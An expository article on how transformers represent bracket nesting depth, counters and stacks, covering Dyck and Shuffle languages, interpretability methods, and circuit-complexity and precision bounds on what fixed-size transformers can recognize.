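# How transformers represent nesting depth, counters and stacks

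## Brackets, counters, stacks and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in present-day language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and predicts the next one. Much of that text is nested. Code has blocks inside blocks, formulas have terms inside parentheses, and sentences have clauses inside clauses. To continue nested text correctly, a model needs some record of which blocks, parentheses or clauses are still open and which of them opened last.

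That record has no upper limit, since one more bracket can always open, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and keeps a vector of fixed length at each token. Researchers mostly use plain strings of brackets to study how a network of fixed size handles nesting of any depth. Some train small transformers on brackets alone. Others examine the internals of a general language model, such as Pythia-1B (roughly one billion parameters), as it processes brackets.

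### One string, token by token

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, illustrate nesting with the string `( [ ] ( ) )`. Reading it from the left gives this:

| Token read | Depth afterwards | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` |
| `[` | 2 | `( [` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` |
| `(` | 2 | `( (` |
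| `)` | 1 | `(` |
| `)` | 0 | empty |

The nesting depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far. The stack is a list that changes only at its top. An opening bracket goes on top (a "push"), and a closing bracket removes the top item (a "pop"), which must be of the same type. The depth is the height of the stack.

The second and fourth rows both have depth 2, but the second row's stack allows `]` as the next closing bracket and the fourth row's allows `)`, so depth alone doesn't determine which closing bracket can come next.

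### Four families of bracket strings

A formal language is a set of strings, usually infinite, and a machine recognizes the language if it correctly classifies any string as in or out of the set. Research in this field relies mostly on four such languages. The examples for the last three use two bracket types, and the depth limit in the third row is 2.

| Language | Which strings belong | A member | Not a member |
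|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | Correctly nested, one bracket type | `( ( ) )` | `( ) ) (` |
| Dyck-k | Correctly nested, k bracket types | `[ ( ) ]` | `( [ ) ]` |
| Dyck-(k, D) | Dyck-k strings whose depth never exceeds D | `( [ ] ( ) )` | `( [ ( ) ] )` |
| Shuffle-k | k Dyck-1 strings, each with its own bracket type, interleaved | `( [ ) ]` | `] ) [ (` |

A Dyck-1 string must have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and its depth must never drop below zero. The string `( ) ) (` has two brackets of each kind but is not in Dyck-1, because its depth falls to minus one at the third token.

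One argument for the depth limit D comes from human language. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep in human sentences. On that view, Dyck-(k, D) is closer to real language than Dyck-k is.

Unlike Dyck-k, Shuffle-k lets brackets of different types cross, as long as each type balances by itself. For example, `( [ ) ]` belongs to Shuffle-2 but not to Dyck-2.

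### What a counter can do and where a stack becomes necessary

A counter is a memory that holds one whole number. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) formally defines a machine that can add one to the number at each token, subtract one, leave it unchanged or reset it to zero. The machine can check only whether the number is zero. One counter is enough to recognize Dyck-1. The machine adds one for `(`, subtracts one for `)`, rejects the string if a closing bracket arrives when the count is zero, and accepts it if the count is zero at the end.

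Recognizing Shuffle-k takes k counters, one per bracket type. On `( [ ) ]`, the round counter rises to 1, then the square counter rises to 1, and then each returns to 0. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, describe the same procedure with k stacks, each holding one type of bracket. The two descriptions are equivalent because a stack of identical items carries no information beyond its height. The "stack representations" in the paper's title are stack depths, that is, counters.

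Counters cannot recognize correct nesting when there are two or more bracket types. Merrill explains this by counting memory states. Suppose a string begins with 20 opening brackets, each either round or square. There are 2^20 such beginnings, a little over a million, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. A machine that recognizes Dyck-2 must therefore be in a different state after each one. Two counters that change by at most one per token can reach at most 41 × 41 = 1,681 combinations of values in 20 steps. Adding counters only postpones the failure to longer strings, because the number of counter combinations grows as a power of the length, while the number of possible stacks doubles with every opening bracket.

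(The argument assumes one update per token. A machine free to take any number of steps between tokens could pack an entire stack into one enormous number and manage with two counters.)

A depth limit makes the number of possible stacks finite. With two bracket types and a depth of at most 4, there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible stacks, and a machine could store a complete list of them.

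Brackets stand for nested structure in general because of a theorem by Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. They proved that every context-free language (a language whose grammar may put phrases inside phrases without limit) can be made from some Dyck language by keeping only the strings that fit a pattern checkable with finite memory, then rewriting each symbol by a fixed rule. The theorem is about sets of strings, so it takes experiments to find out whether a network that handles brackets well uses the same parts to handle Python.

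### Depth, top bracket, whole stack

A model might track the nesting depth, the type of the bracket on top of the stack, or the whole stack. Much of the disagreement about transformers and brackets comes from confusing these three, so it helps to work out which of them a task requires.

The usual task is to predict, after every token, which tokens may legally come next. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives the rule for bounded Dyck strings. Any opening bracket is legal if the depth is below the maximum, D. If the depth is above zero, the only legal closing bracket is the one that matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The string may end if the depth is zero. The legal next tokens therefore depend only on the depth and the type of the bracket at the top of the stack.

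Dyck-1 has only one bracket type, so the answer depends only on whether the depth is zero, though a model must still count somehow to determine this. For Shuffle-k, the answer depends on which of the k counters are above zero, and several closing brackets may be legal at once.

The prefixes `( [ (` and `[ ( (` both have depth 3 and a round bracket on top of the stack, so the same tokens can legally come next. But the rest of the stack differs, and after another `)`, the next closing bracket must be `]` in the first case and `)` in the second. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries only a running summary forward, so to predict that bracket correctly, its summary must already contain this difference before the `)` arrives. A transformer can still access the vectors of all earlier tokens, so it could in principle work out the new top of the stack at each step without ever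 storing a stack. Correct predictions therefore do not show that a transformer stores a stack.

The same distinctions affect how accurate a model appears. Ji and colleagues tested Pythia-1B with four bracket types. At positions where the string continued with a closing bracket, the model's accuracy was 59.5%, but 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which were also legal at most of these positions. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time. The lower figure depends both on whether the model predicts a closing bracket and on whether it picks the type that matches the top of the stack.

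### The parts of a transformer

**The residual stream.** A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and usually adds information about the token's position. Each layer then adds something to each token's vector, which researchers call the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the vector at any layer as the embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier components have added. Because the vector is a sum, researchers can examine each component's contribution, and most of the methods below depend on this. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feed-forward network, which makes 144 components. The model that Tiwari and colleagues trained on brackets has one layer and four heads.

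**Attention.** An attention head moves information between tokens. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives this exact definition. The head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It scores each visible token by taking the dot product of the current token's query and that token's key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. In a model that predicts the next token, only the current token and those before it are visible.

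If all scores are equal, the head averages over everything so far, which is called uniform attention. If one score is far above the others, the head in effect copies information from a single earlier token. Either way the result is an average, which gives proportions rather than totals. Ten identical vectors have the same average as two, so a head cannot simply add up brackets.

After attention, the **feed-forward layer** processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. It applies a linear map, sets negative numbers to zero (in the simplest version), and applies a second linear map. Without the middle step, the two maps would be equivalent to a single linear map, and the layer couldn't test conditions. For example, a unit that receives the difference between two quantities stays at zero until the first exceeds the second.

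**Layer normalization** standardizes the residual stream vector before a component reads it or, in some designs, after the component has written to it. The model subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. This keeps the numbers in a manageable range during training, but it also erases any quantity encoded only in the vector's overall length. For example, (0.2, −0.2) and (0.02, −0.02) both become (1, −1) before the learned scale and shift. The quantity survives if other entries in the same vector stay fixed, because its size can then be measured relative to theirs.

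Barez and colleagues note that interpretability researchers often treat layer normalization as a simple rescaling, which is a good approximation for one fixed input. Layer normalization needs more attention when studying counts, because its scaling factor can change from token to token along with the count.

### How researchers look inside

**Linear probes.** A linear probe is a linear map that researchers fit to predict a known quantity from a model's activations (the vectors it computes while running). To probe for depth, they run the model on many bracket strings, collect the vectors at one layer, and fit weights so that the weighted sum of each vector's entries is close to the true depth. They then test the probe on new strings. Bracket strings suit this method well because the true depth and top type are known exactly at every token.

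To judge a probe's high score, researchers need a comparison, such as the control tasks described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), in which they shuffle the labels at random and refit the probe. If the probe still does well, it has memorized its training data and reveals little about the model. Linear probes tend to pass this check better than more complicated ones. Belinkov's larger warning is that researchers fit the probe separately from the model, so its success shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Tiwari and colleagues say the same of their own results on stack depth and make no causal claim.

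A probe's accuracy also depends on which quantity it targets. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. The activations did encode the board, but by who owned each piece. A failed probe for depth could likewise mean that the model encodes some related quantity.

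**Ablation.** To test whether a model uses a component, a direction or an attention link, researchers remove it from the running model and measure how the predictions change. They may set a component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or delete only the part that lies in certain directions, and the results depend on which they choose. For directions, Ji and colleagues' criterion is that deleting the ones that carry a variable should do much more damage than deleting the same number of random directions. Whichever method is used, a null result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the removed part, since another component may do the same job.

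**Activation patching** means overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example for non-experts with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the Colosseum prompt but replace the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the inserted activation carried the relevant information.

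With brackets, one could run the model on `( (`, insert an activation from a run on `( [`, and see whether the predicted closing bracket changes from `)` to `]`. This method has an advantage over setting activations to zero because the model actually produces the inserted activation on some input.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features that researchers didn't think to probe for. It is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large list of learned directions, with a penalty for using many at once. For each activation, it returns a few directions and a strength for each. The list has more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, often several times more, because many researchers suspect that models use nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Researchers then look at the texts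 on which each direction is active and try to work out what it represents.

Probes and SAEs both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that models represent concepts as directions, which they scale and add together. The strong version is that all features are directions, and the weak version is that some are. Lee and colleagues trace the idea's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and others, and count 447 new papers in 2025 that use the term.

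The strong version has known counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and others represent numbers on a spiral when they add. The weak version is hard to refute because one good example makes it true, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis.

Nesting depth is an awkward case for either version of the hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates features that encode whether something is present, such as "this text is in French", from features that encode a value, such as depth. In the hypothesis's simplest form, a depth of six would lie in the same direction as a depth of three and reach twice as far. Researchers disagree about whether trained models do anything like this.

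### Four views of what trained models do

The literature has four accounts of how trained transformers track brackets and similar counts. The accounts are not mutually exclusive, since a model might represent depth in one way and find the top bracket in another.

1. The depth is a magnitude code, given by how far the activation extends along one fixed direction.
2. A count is a point on a curve that winds through several dimensions of the activation space, a feature manifold.
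3. The model stores no stack, and attention finds the matching open bracket among the earlier tokens whenever a prediction calls for it.
4. The model does store the stack, as a slot code: a sum of vectors, one for the content of each level, spread over many directions of the residual stream.

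## What a transformer of fixed size can track in principle

Some ways of tracking nested brackets must fail beyond a certain depth or length, whatever weights a transformer has. All four accounts describe trained models, so they have to fit within these limits.

### The memory argument

A counter that runs from 0 to n has n + 1 possible values, so storing it takes about log2(n) bits, which is 10 bits for a count up to a thousand and 20 for a count up to a million. A stack needs far more, because with k bracket types there are k^D different stacks of depth D, and telling them apart takes D × log2(k) bits. For four types and a depth of 100, that is 200 bits, whereas the depth alone fits in seven.

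A vector with a fixed number of entries of fixed precision holds a fixed number of bits, and a recurrent network carries forward only one such vector. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network whose state has d entries of p bits each is a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states) with 2^(p × d) states. Once there are more possible stacks than states, two different stacks must produce the same vector, and the network will treat them alike whatever brackets follow.

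In practice that point is a long way off. A thousand entries of 16 bits make 16,000 bits, which is room for a stack of 8,000 brackets of four types. So an unbounded stack cannot fit in one vector, but a model need not run out of room on any program or sentence that a person would write. (Whether a network could read and update so dense a code is a separate question.)

A transformer also keeps the vectors of all earlier tokens, and each item on the stack is one of those tokens. So it doesn't need a copy of the stack if it can find the right token. Identifying one token out of n takes only log2(n) bits, however deep the stack is.

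*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage with a task called index lookup. The model reads N symbols and then a position number, and must output the symbol at that position. The argument for recurrent networks involves two people, Alice, who has the symbols, and Bob, who has the position number. Alice runs the network over her symbols and sends Bob the resulting state, and Bob finishes the run. Since Bob might have any position number, the state must contain all N symbols, so a state with p-bit entries needs at least N/p entries.

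A one-layer transformer can do the same task with a width that grows only as log N, because that many dimensions can hold N nearly perpendicular vectors. The transformer labels each position with one of these vectors. The query for a position then scores high against that position's key and low against all others, so softmax puts at least three quarters of the weight on the right token.

An index lookup task gives the transformer the position to read, but with brackets the transformer must work out which earlier token is on top of the stack. Most of the theory is about whether it can do this with a fixed number of layers.

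### Upper bounds, constructions and assumptions

An upper bound shows that all transformers of a given kind, whatever their weights, recognize only languages in a certain class. The class may also contain languages that none of them can recognize. A construction gives weights, or a program that compiles into weights, for a transformer that recognizes one particular language. This proves that such a transformer exists, though training may never find it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that most results for a single forward pass are upper bounds.

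"Single forward pass" means the model reads the string and answers immediately. Writing out intermediate steps first (chain of thought) makes the model much more powerful, and we discuss it in a later section.

Theoretical results about brackets appear to contradict each other mostly because they rest on different assumptions about attention and arithmetic. Real models use softmax attention. Theorists often replace it with unique hard attention, in which a head copies from the one token with the highest score, or average hard attention, in which it averages over all tokens that tie for the highest score. Numerical precision may be fixed, grow with the logarithm of the input length, or be unlimited. The number of layers stays fixed, and usually the width does too. If the width could grow freely with the input, a model could gather the entire string at one position and do the rest of the computation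 in a feed-forward layer, so asking what it can track would be pointless.

What a transformer must track also depends on whether it is recognizing or generating strings. A recognizer must reject every incorrect string, whereas a generator only continues correct prefixes and so doesn't have to detect earlier errors.

### One bracket among many

Michael Hahn published an early and influential limit in 2020. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) summarizes it as showing that Lipschitz-bounded transformers cannot recognize or generate Dyck languages at arbitrary lengths. A transformer is Lipschitz-bounded if a change in any component's input changes that component's output by at most a fixed multiple of the input change.

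If attention scores stay within a fixed range, softmax gives each of n tokens a weight of order 1/n, so changing one bracket changes a head's output at the last token by order 1/n. For example, if a head averages +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one, reversing one bracket moves the average by 2/n, which is 0.002 for a thousand tokens and 0.000002 for a million. Reversing one bracket always makes a correct string incorrect, but later layers can enlarge the difference only by a fixed factor, so the outputs for the correct and incorrect strings get closer together as the strings get longer.

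Hahn's argument rules out a fixed margin of confidence. With exact arithmetic, the output could still stay on the right side of the threshold at every length, by a margin that shrinks as the input grows.

Hahn's result also depends heavily on the Lipschitz assumption. Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation, so when the standard deviation is tiny, it can amplify a tiny difference to full size. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave layer normalization out of their formal definitions and warn that, depending on how it is modeled, it can drastically change what transformers can express. So Hahn's result is an upper bound on what transformers can do if they cannot amplify small differences without limit, and a construction can get around it by letting some numbers become very large.

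### Attention that copies from one token

Unique hard attention avoids dilution, since one token gets all the weight. The price is that a head can no longer count.

Transformers with unique hard attention and no positional encoding can recognize every star-free language and no others, when masking lets each token attend only to earlier ones. Lin and Barcelo (2025) present this result in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*.

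A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols by joining strings, taking unions and taking complements, without the "repeat any number of times" operation. Bergsträßer and colleagues give the example of strings with any number of a's followed by any number of b's, which form a star-free language because they are the strings over a and b in which no b comes directly before an a. The strings consisting of an even number of a's do not form a star-free language. When the finite automaton for a star-free language reads the same block of symbols over and over, its state after each repetition eventually stops changing, whereas the automaton for an even number of a's keeps alternating between two states.

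Dyck-(k, D) passes this test. If its automaton reads the same block of brackets repeatedly and the block opens more brackets than it closes, the depth eventually exceeds D and the automaton rejects. If the block closes more than it opens, the depth eventually falls below zero and the automaton also rejects. If the two balance, the block removes some items from the stack and puts the same number back. From the second repetition on, it removes the items it added the time before, so either the bracket types don't match and the automaton rejects, or the stack stops changing. Transformers with unique hard attention can therefore recognize bounded nesting for any fixed k and D.

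Unbounded Dyck-1 is not, because it has infinitely many depths to distinguish and no finite automaton recognizes it at all.

Positional encodings add some power, but transformers with unique hard attention still recognize only languages in AC0, for reasons Lin and Barcelo describe. AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the input length, where each gate can take any number of inputs. In a string of length n, the embeddings have on the order of n possible values, one for each combination of symbol and position. A hard-attention head combines only two vectors, the token's own and the one it copies, so the next layer has at most on the order of n² possible vectors, and the layer after that n⁴. With a fixed number of layers, the number of possible vectors stays polynomial in n, so a circuit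 can give each one a short label and look up every step in a table.

AC0 circuits cannot compute majority or test whether two symbols occur equally often, so they cannot recognize Dyck-1 with unbounded depth. Adding n opening brackets before a string of n brackets and n closing brackets after it keeps the depth from falling below zero within the original string. The longer string is therefore correctly nested exactly when the original has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so an AC0 circuit that recognized Dyck-1 could also test whether those numbers are equal.

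A head with unique hard attention only copies, so more precise arithmetic doesn't help it. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the AC0 bound for transformers with such heads holds even with arbitrary rational numbers.

### Attention that averages

Heads that average can compare counts. For average hard attention and softmax attention with precision that grows as log n, the upper bound is the larger class TC0. Its circuits have fixed depth and polynomial size, like those of AC0, but can also use gates that output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

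Kolaitis and Sengupta sketch the proof, which replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit and connects the circuits in the same order. Averaging n numbers of about log n bits needs majority gates, but only a fixed number of layers of them. Because the transformer also has a fixed number of layers, the complete circuit has fixed depth.

Dyck-k lies in TC0 for every k, with no depth limit. A circuit can check a string like this:

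1. At every position, count opening and closing brackets and subtract to get the depth.
2. Check that the depth never falls below zero and is zero at the end.
3. For every opening bracket and every later closing bracket, decide whether they are partners. They are if the depth just after the opening bracket equals the depth just before the closing one and the depth is never lower in between.
4. Check that all partners have the same type.

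The third step involves about n²/2 pairs, but the circuit handles them in parallel, so its depth doesn't grow with n. Dyck-k therefore seems well suited to a parallel machine, even though one might have expected it to require a stack.

TC0 is an upper bound, so Dyck-k's membership in it means only that this theorem doesn't rule Dyck-k out, not that a transformer can recognize it. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a converse result, that transformers with logarithmic precision capture all of TC0 if their width can grow polynomially with input length. That result doesn't cover models of fixed width, which need a separate construction.

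Papers on transformers and TC0 often assume that TC0 ≠ NC1. NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth that grows as log n. It contains TC0 and every regular language (every language that some finite automaton recognizes), but nobody knows whether TC0 also contains every regular language. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer with logarithmic precision can imitate certain finite automata on long inputs.

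Many open problems in complexity theory were solved in 2026, but whether TC0 equals NC1 still appears to be open. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, from June 2026, calls strong lower bounds against general TC0 circuits a central open problem. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open even whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, from October, still treats TC0 ≠ NC1 as a conjecture.

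In November Anthropic released a machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of polynomials by how many additions and multiplications they need. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not imply the analogous separation for Boolean circuits, and that the proof's techniques are not strong enough to separate the traditional classes. Whether TC0 ≠ NC1 therefore still appears to be open. The bracket language Dyck-k is in TC0 whether or not the two classes are equal.

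### C-RASP and its program for Dyck-1

C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs compile into transformers with softmax attention, so a program for a task shows that a transformer can do it. At every position in the string, a program computes true-or-false values and whole-number counts. It can test which symbol is at the position, combine truth values with "and", "or" and "not", and add, subtract and compare counts. The only operation that moves information between positions is counting the positions so far where a given truth value is true.

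That is enough for Dyck-1:

```
opens(i)  := number of positions j ≤ i that hold "("
closes(i) := number of positions j ≤ i that hold ")"
below(i)  := closes(i) > opens(i)
faults(i) := number of positions j ≤ i where below(j) is true
accept(i) := opens(i) = closes(i)  and  faults(i) = 0
```

On the string `( ) ) (`, which is not in Dyck-1, the program computes these values:

| Token | opens | closes | below | faults | accept |
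|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| `)` | 1 | 1 | false | 0 | true |
| `)` | 1 | 2 | true | 1 | false |
| `(` | 2 | 2 | false | 1 | false |

The program correctly accepts after the second token, since `( )` is in Dyck-1. At the third token the depth drops below zero, and from then on the fault count keeps the program from accepting.

To compile a count, one sets the query and key weights to zero. The head then attends uniformly and returns the fraction of positions so far at which the truth value holds. A fraction is as good as a count for this program, because `closes > opens` holds exactly when the fraction of closing brackets exceeds the fraction of opening ones. The program needs two layers, since `faults` counts something that depends on earlier counts. (The section on the first view explains how uniform attention yields the depth itself and what that costs.)

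*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* also includes a proof that C-RASP can express Dyck-(k, D), although C-RASP has no stack and no way to look anything up. The depth limit makes this possible because it lets a fixed set of counters replace the stack. If an opening bracket's level is the depth just after it, and a closing bracket's level is the depth just before it, then matching brackets share a level. Opening and closing brackets alternate at each level, because a second bracket cannot open there until the first has closed.

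The program counts opening and closing brackets separately for each combination of level and type. If every closing bracket so far has matched, the type currently open at a level has one more opening than closing bracket, and every other type has equal numbers of each. A closing bracket of the wrong type therefore gives its type more closing than opening brackets at that level. In `( [ ) ]`, for example, the `)` is at level 2, which then has one round closing bracket and no round opening bracket. The program records a fault, as the Dyck-1 program does when the depth goes negative.

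The program needs k × D pairs of counts, plus a check that the depth stays between zero and the limit D. Without a depth limit, it would need infinitely many pairs.

No C-RASP program can avoid this. Such a program can carry information forward only by counting, so it is in effect a fixed set of counters, and Merrill's argument about counter machines applies to it. On long enough strings, there are more possible stacks than combinations of counts.

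The failure doesn't carry over from C-RASP to transformers. In C-RASP every head gives all tokens equal weight, whereas an ordinary transformer head can select which earlier token to read based on the content of the current token. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* quantifies this difference with a theorem about a family of retrieval tasks with a size parameter m. A single softmax head can solve the task with a width proportional to m, but any C-RASP program for it has a size of at least order 2^m/m. For m = 20, ignoring constants, that is a width of 20 against a program size of about 52,000.

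C-RASP and unique hard attention can each express tasks that the other cannot. C-RASP can express unbounded Dyck-1, which lies outside AC0 and is therefore beyond unique hard attention. Unique hard attention can find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, a basic task that C-RASP cannot express.

### Why one layer is not enough

The Dyck-1 program needs two layers. With two bracket types, a single layer runs into trouble even at a depth of two.

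Bhattamishra and colleagues prove this with a different split of the input, in which Alice holds the symbols at the odd positions and Bob those at the even positions. They can compute a one-layer transformer's output together without sending each other the symbols, because each head's output depends only on a weighted sum over all tokens and the total of the weights. Alice and Bob each compute their own share of these sums and exchange the results. With width m, H heads and p-bit numbers, this takes 3 × m × H × (p + log N) bits.

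Next comes the question of how many bits the task itself requires. Consider strings that consist of adjacent pairs, such as `( ) [ ] ( )`. Alice holds all the opening brackets and Bob all the closing ones. The string is correct only if each of Bob's brackets matches the type of Alice's, and to check that two lists of N/2 binary choices are identical, they must exchange at least about N/2 bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues sharpen this to N − 1 bits for Dyck-2 with a depth limit of two. It follows that

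m × H ≥ (N − 1) / (3 × (p + log N)).

The width times the number of heads must grow in proportion to input length, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 16-bit numbers, this product must be at least about 1,000 for strings of 100,000 tokens and about 9,300 for strings of a million tokens.

A recurrent network avoids this problem because it reads the brackets in order and never needs to remember more than two open ones. A two-layer transformer constructed by Yao and colleagues, discussed under the third view, also avoids it. Bhattamishra and colleagues add that no communication argument of this type can prove such a bound for two layers. The bound therefore comes from having only one attention step, and nothing suggests that a weaker version holds for deeper models.

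The bound is also weak at ordinary lengths. The one-layer transformer of width 256 that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained already performed poorly beyond 100 tokens. The inequality requires almost no width at that length, so something other than this bound must have caused the poor performance.

### Dyck-k of any depth without positional encoding

The strongest positive result here is Hayakawa and Sato's construction of a five-layer transformer that recognizes Dyck-k for any number k of bracket types, with no limit on depth or length. Its width grows as log k, which is about the number of bits needed to give each bracket type its own label. The transformer uses no positional encoding, but it does need masking and a special token at the start of the string.

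The start token is what makes up for the missing positions. If a head attends equally to everything so far, the start token's share of the average is 1/2 after one bracket, 1/3 after two, and so on, so the share reveals how far along the string the model is. The layers then work as follows:

1. The first layer turns this information into an angle for each position, which it stores as a cosine and a sine.
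2. The second computes the depth at each token, with a value of +1 for opening brackets and −1 for closing ones.
3. The third computes the depth plus one. A closing bracket needs this number to find its partner, because the depth after a closing bracket is one lower than the depth after the opening bracket it matches.
4. In the fourth, each closing bracket attends to the nearest earlier opening bracket at the matching depth and compares types.
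5. The fifth checks that no comparison failed anywhere and that the final depth is zero.

In `( [ ] )` the depths are 1, 2, 1 and 0. The `]` has depth 1, so it matches the latest opening bracket with depth 2, which is `[`. The `)` has depth 0, so it matches the latest opening bracket with depth 1, which is `(` because `[` has depth 2.

This procedure keeps a depth and a position in each token's vector, and attention uses them to find each bracket's partner without storing a stack. C-RASP can count but has no way to look something up. The transformer can do both, which lets it overcome the limit on Dyck-2.

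A transformer needs only three layers to generate Dyck-k. After computing position and depth, it finds the top of the stack by attending to the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth.

Shuffle-k is harder to generate than to recognize, which reverses the usual order. Recognizing it takes three layers and a width of order log k. For generation, Hayakawa and Sato give a construction whose width is proportional to k, and they prove that no network can generate Shuffle-k with a width that grows more slowly than k/log k. Generation needs the extra width because any subset of the k bracket types may be open at once, and the output has to distinguish all 2^k subsets.

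Without a start token, a nine-layer version of the construction recognizes Dyck-k with probability at least 1 − 1/k, provided the embeddings meet a mild condition. It creates its own start signal from the first two tokens, which works only if they differ.

Hayakawa and Sato assume real numbers with infinite precision, and some steps of their construction involve very large values. They say it is unclear whether the construction would work in floating point, and they point to the trend towards models that use 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Their theorem shows that the architecture has the right operations for unbounded nesting, but not that any physical computer could run this particular model on long strings.

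### How precision changes the verdict

The TC0 results let precision grow with the length of the input, although a million tokens need only about 20 bits. Real models use a fixed number format. If that format stays fixed while strings get longer, transformers can recognize only a smaller class of languages.

*A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) analyzes transformers with masked softmax attention, no positional encoding, fixed-size floating-point numbers, and sums computed from left to right. For any given query, a head keeps running totals of the weights and of the weighted values, then divides the second total by the first. Each total can take only finitely many values, and there are finitely many possible queries, so the whole head is a finite automaton, even though the list of tokens it attends to keeps growing.

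It is also a limited kind of automaton. The sum of the weights can only go up, and in floating point it eventually stops growing. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and in 32-bit arithmetic the same happens at 16,777,216. If the same block of tokens keeps repeating, the sum of the weighted values also settles, so the head can't cycle forever. Nowak and colleagues show that stacking heads and layers doesn't change this, and that the complete transformer recognizes only star-free languages, however many layers it has and however wide it is. It therefore can't recognize unbounded Dyck-1, although a five-line C-RASP program can.

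This is an upper bound. Under an assumption they call free wiring, Nowak and colleagues show that it is tight, meaning that every star-free language has a transformer that recognizes it. Free wiring lets the maps between a model's parts be any functions on their finite sets of values. Real layers compute only particular kinds of functions, and how close they come to the bound is a separate question.

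The table below compares the results. "Open" means the theorem in that row neither rules out a transformer for the language nor provides one.

| Assumptions | Result | Kind | Dyck-(k, D) | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention, masked, no positions | exactly star-free | both | yes | no | no |
| Softmax, fixed precision, masked, no positions, sums from left to right | only star-free | upper bound | open | no | no |
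| Softmax, fixed precision | only AC0 | upper bound | open | no | no |
| Softmax, logarithmic precision | only TC0 | upper bound | open | open | open |
| C-RASP programs | compiled transformers | construction | yes | yes | no program exists |
| Hayakawa and Sato, infinite precision | explicit weights | construction | not treated | yes | yes |

The third row matters because most real models have positional encodings, which the compositional theory doesn't cover. An encoder with unlimited position information could introduce non-regular behaviour by itself. But the AC0 bound that Kolaitis and Sengupta report for fixed precision still excludes unbounded Dyck-1.

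What a fixed-precision transformer can recognize also depends on how attention treats very small weights. Nowak and colleagues consider a variant called sharp attention, in which a token has no effect if its weight is too small to change the running sum of weights. Such an attention head can record that an item has appeared but can never erase that record. A transformer with sharp attention therefore cannot recognize even unnested pairs such as `( ) ( ) ( )` at unlimited length, because the state has to return to "nothing open" after every pair. Lower layers with access to the previous token solve this problem for a depth of one, but not for a depth of two.

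Ordinary floating-point attention avoids this limit because rounding can drop a token's contribution to one sum but keep its contribution to the other. The head described earlier gives every token a weight of 1 and uses the values +1 and −1. In 16-bit arithmetic, its sum of weights stops growing at 2,048, after 2,048 tokens. Its sum of values still changes by exactly one with each bracket, as long as the depth stays below 2,048. After the first 2,048 tokens, the head therefore outputs the depth divided by 2,048, however long the string becomes, so rounding has turned an average over the whole string into a counter with a maximum value. If the computer instead calculated each weight as 1/n and rounded it before adding, the weights would eventually round to zero and the count would be lost.

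For a real model with a fixed number format, then, the "no" in the Dyck-1 column is correct, but the model may fail only at depths that no text reaches. A small model that can recognize only star-free languages isn't necessarily limited to shallow structure, either. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that for some languages the smallest finite automaton is doubly exponentially larger than a transformer with unique hard attention. Their proof uses transformers whose size is polynomial in a number N and which check a counter, written out in the input, as it runs from 0 to 2^(2^N), which is more than four billion for N = 5.

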